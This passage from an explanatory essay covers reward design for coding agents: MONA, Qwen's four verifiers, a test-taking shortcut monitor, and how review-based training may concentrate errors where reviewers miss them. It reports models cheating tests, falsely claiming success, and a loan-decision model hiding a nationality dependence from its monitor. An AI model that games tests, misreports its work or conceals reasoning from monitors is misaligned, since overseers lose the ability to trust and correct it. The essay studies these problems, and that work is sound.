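A defender replied that a lab could measure the benefit without identifying the problem. Suppose a coding agent learns in ordinary training to leave out error checks because they slow the program down. This causes errors in production, which the developers attribute to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they also trained a second agent with MONA, they might find that its code caused fewer later bugs. They could then adopt the method without learning what the first agent had done wrong. The sceptic found this at least plausible, and the two largely agreed that the cost of such a comparison is one reason labs might not try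 it.

Comparing two agents by how often their changes need later bug fixes would take a large experiment. If the rates were 4% and 3%, a team would need about 5,300 independent changes from each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to wait months for the bugs to appear.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised more monitoring first.

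### Four verifiers at Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team has since tried monitoring and several other kinds of reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes four verifiers, each for a different kind of task, and measures what each contributes to training.

| Verifier | Task | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, plus a monitor that checks how the agent got its answer | Repairs to existing software | Passes obtained through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
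| A judge that operates the finished page in a browser | Web pages | The score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies to the agent | Everyday engineering work | An internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
| An agent that inspects and tests the finished code | Whole repositories | With 9,139 training examples, selected ones gave a score of 23.5 and random ones 21.6 |

The monitor searches the record of each attempt for signs that the agent obtained the solution instead of working it out, and lowers the reward if it finds any. Another model regularly reads new attempts to find shortcuts the monitor doesn't cover yet. The two kinds of pass in the first row add up to 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a team looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. But the monitor also decides which passes count as clean, so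 any shortcut it doesn't recognise would inflate the 60.5% clean-pass rate.

The effect of the browser judge is less certain because the comparison is with the model before any extra training, so some of the six points may come from that training. The fourth result depends on how much data a team has. Training on all 19,050 examples without selection gave 24.8, more than training on the selected half did.

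Users' replies come closest to delayed feedback, since they arrive after somebody has seen the result. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The team then trained a model to favour the kind of work that drew positive replies over the kind that drew negative ones. The labelling can count a user as quietly approving if they accept the result and make a new request. The shop would have accepted the result and moved on to a new request when its service got faster, and a complaint three weeks later would have been in a different conversation.

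None of the four experiments tracked the code after deployment. The Qwen team also writes that fixes for a root cause and workarounds that only suppress a symptom can both pass the tests, and that current pass-or-fail rewards cannot distinguish them.

### Where the remaining errors end up

When human reviewers' verdicts are used as the reward, training makes an agent's work look right to those reviewers, so the errors that remain will be concentrated among those that people tend to miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research, and the same reasoning applies to code.

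Suppose an agent's first thousand changes contain 100 defects that are visible in the diff and 100 that depend on distant code. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible ones and 10% of the distant ones. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

| | Visible defects | Distant defects | Missed in review | Share of defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
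| After training | 10 | 90 | 82 | 18% |

The code is better after training by either count. But the reviewers now catch 18% of the defects instead of 50%, and if they judge the agent by how few problems they find, they will greatly overestimate its improvement. If the hidden defects also help the agent score well, like the shortcut in the earlier illustration, training would make them more common.

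Bowkis and colleagues don't report an experiment on this. They cite figures showing that models make mistakes and cheat. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

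Other experiments give more direct support. In the school maths study by Uesato and colleagues, the model trained only on final answers made more mistakes in the steps nobody had checked. The Qwen team found that models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code when a judge looked only at screenshots and source code, but code length stayed stable when the judge operated the page.

Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications and then decide on them, with a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent whose decisions depended on nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. The researchers got much the same result when they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality. The pressure to make accurate decisions was enough to produce the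 hidden dependence, so we can learn little from the experiment about what a reviewer's penalty adds.

A direct test for code would have fresh reviewers examine changes that the same model wrote before and after training on review verdicts. Researchers would then need a more complete list of the defects, from later failures or much stricter tests, to see whether reviewers missed a larger share of them after training.
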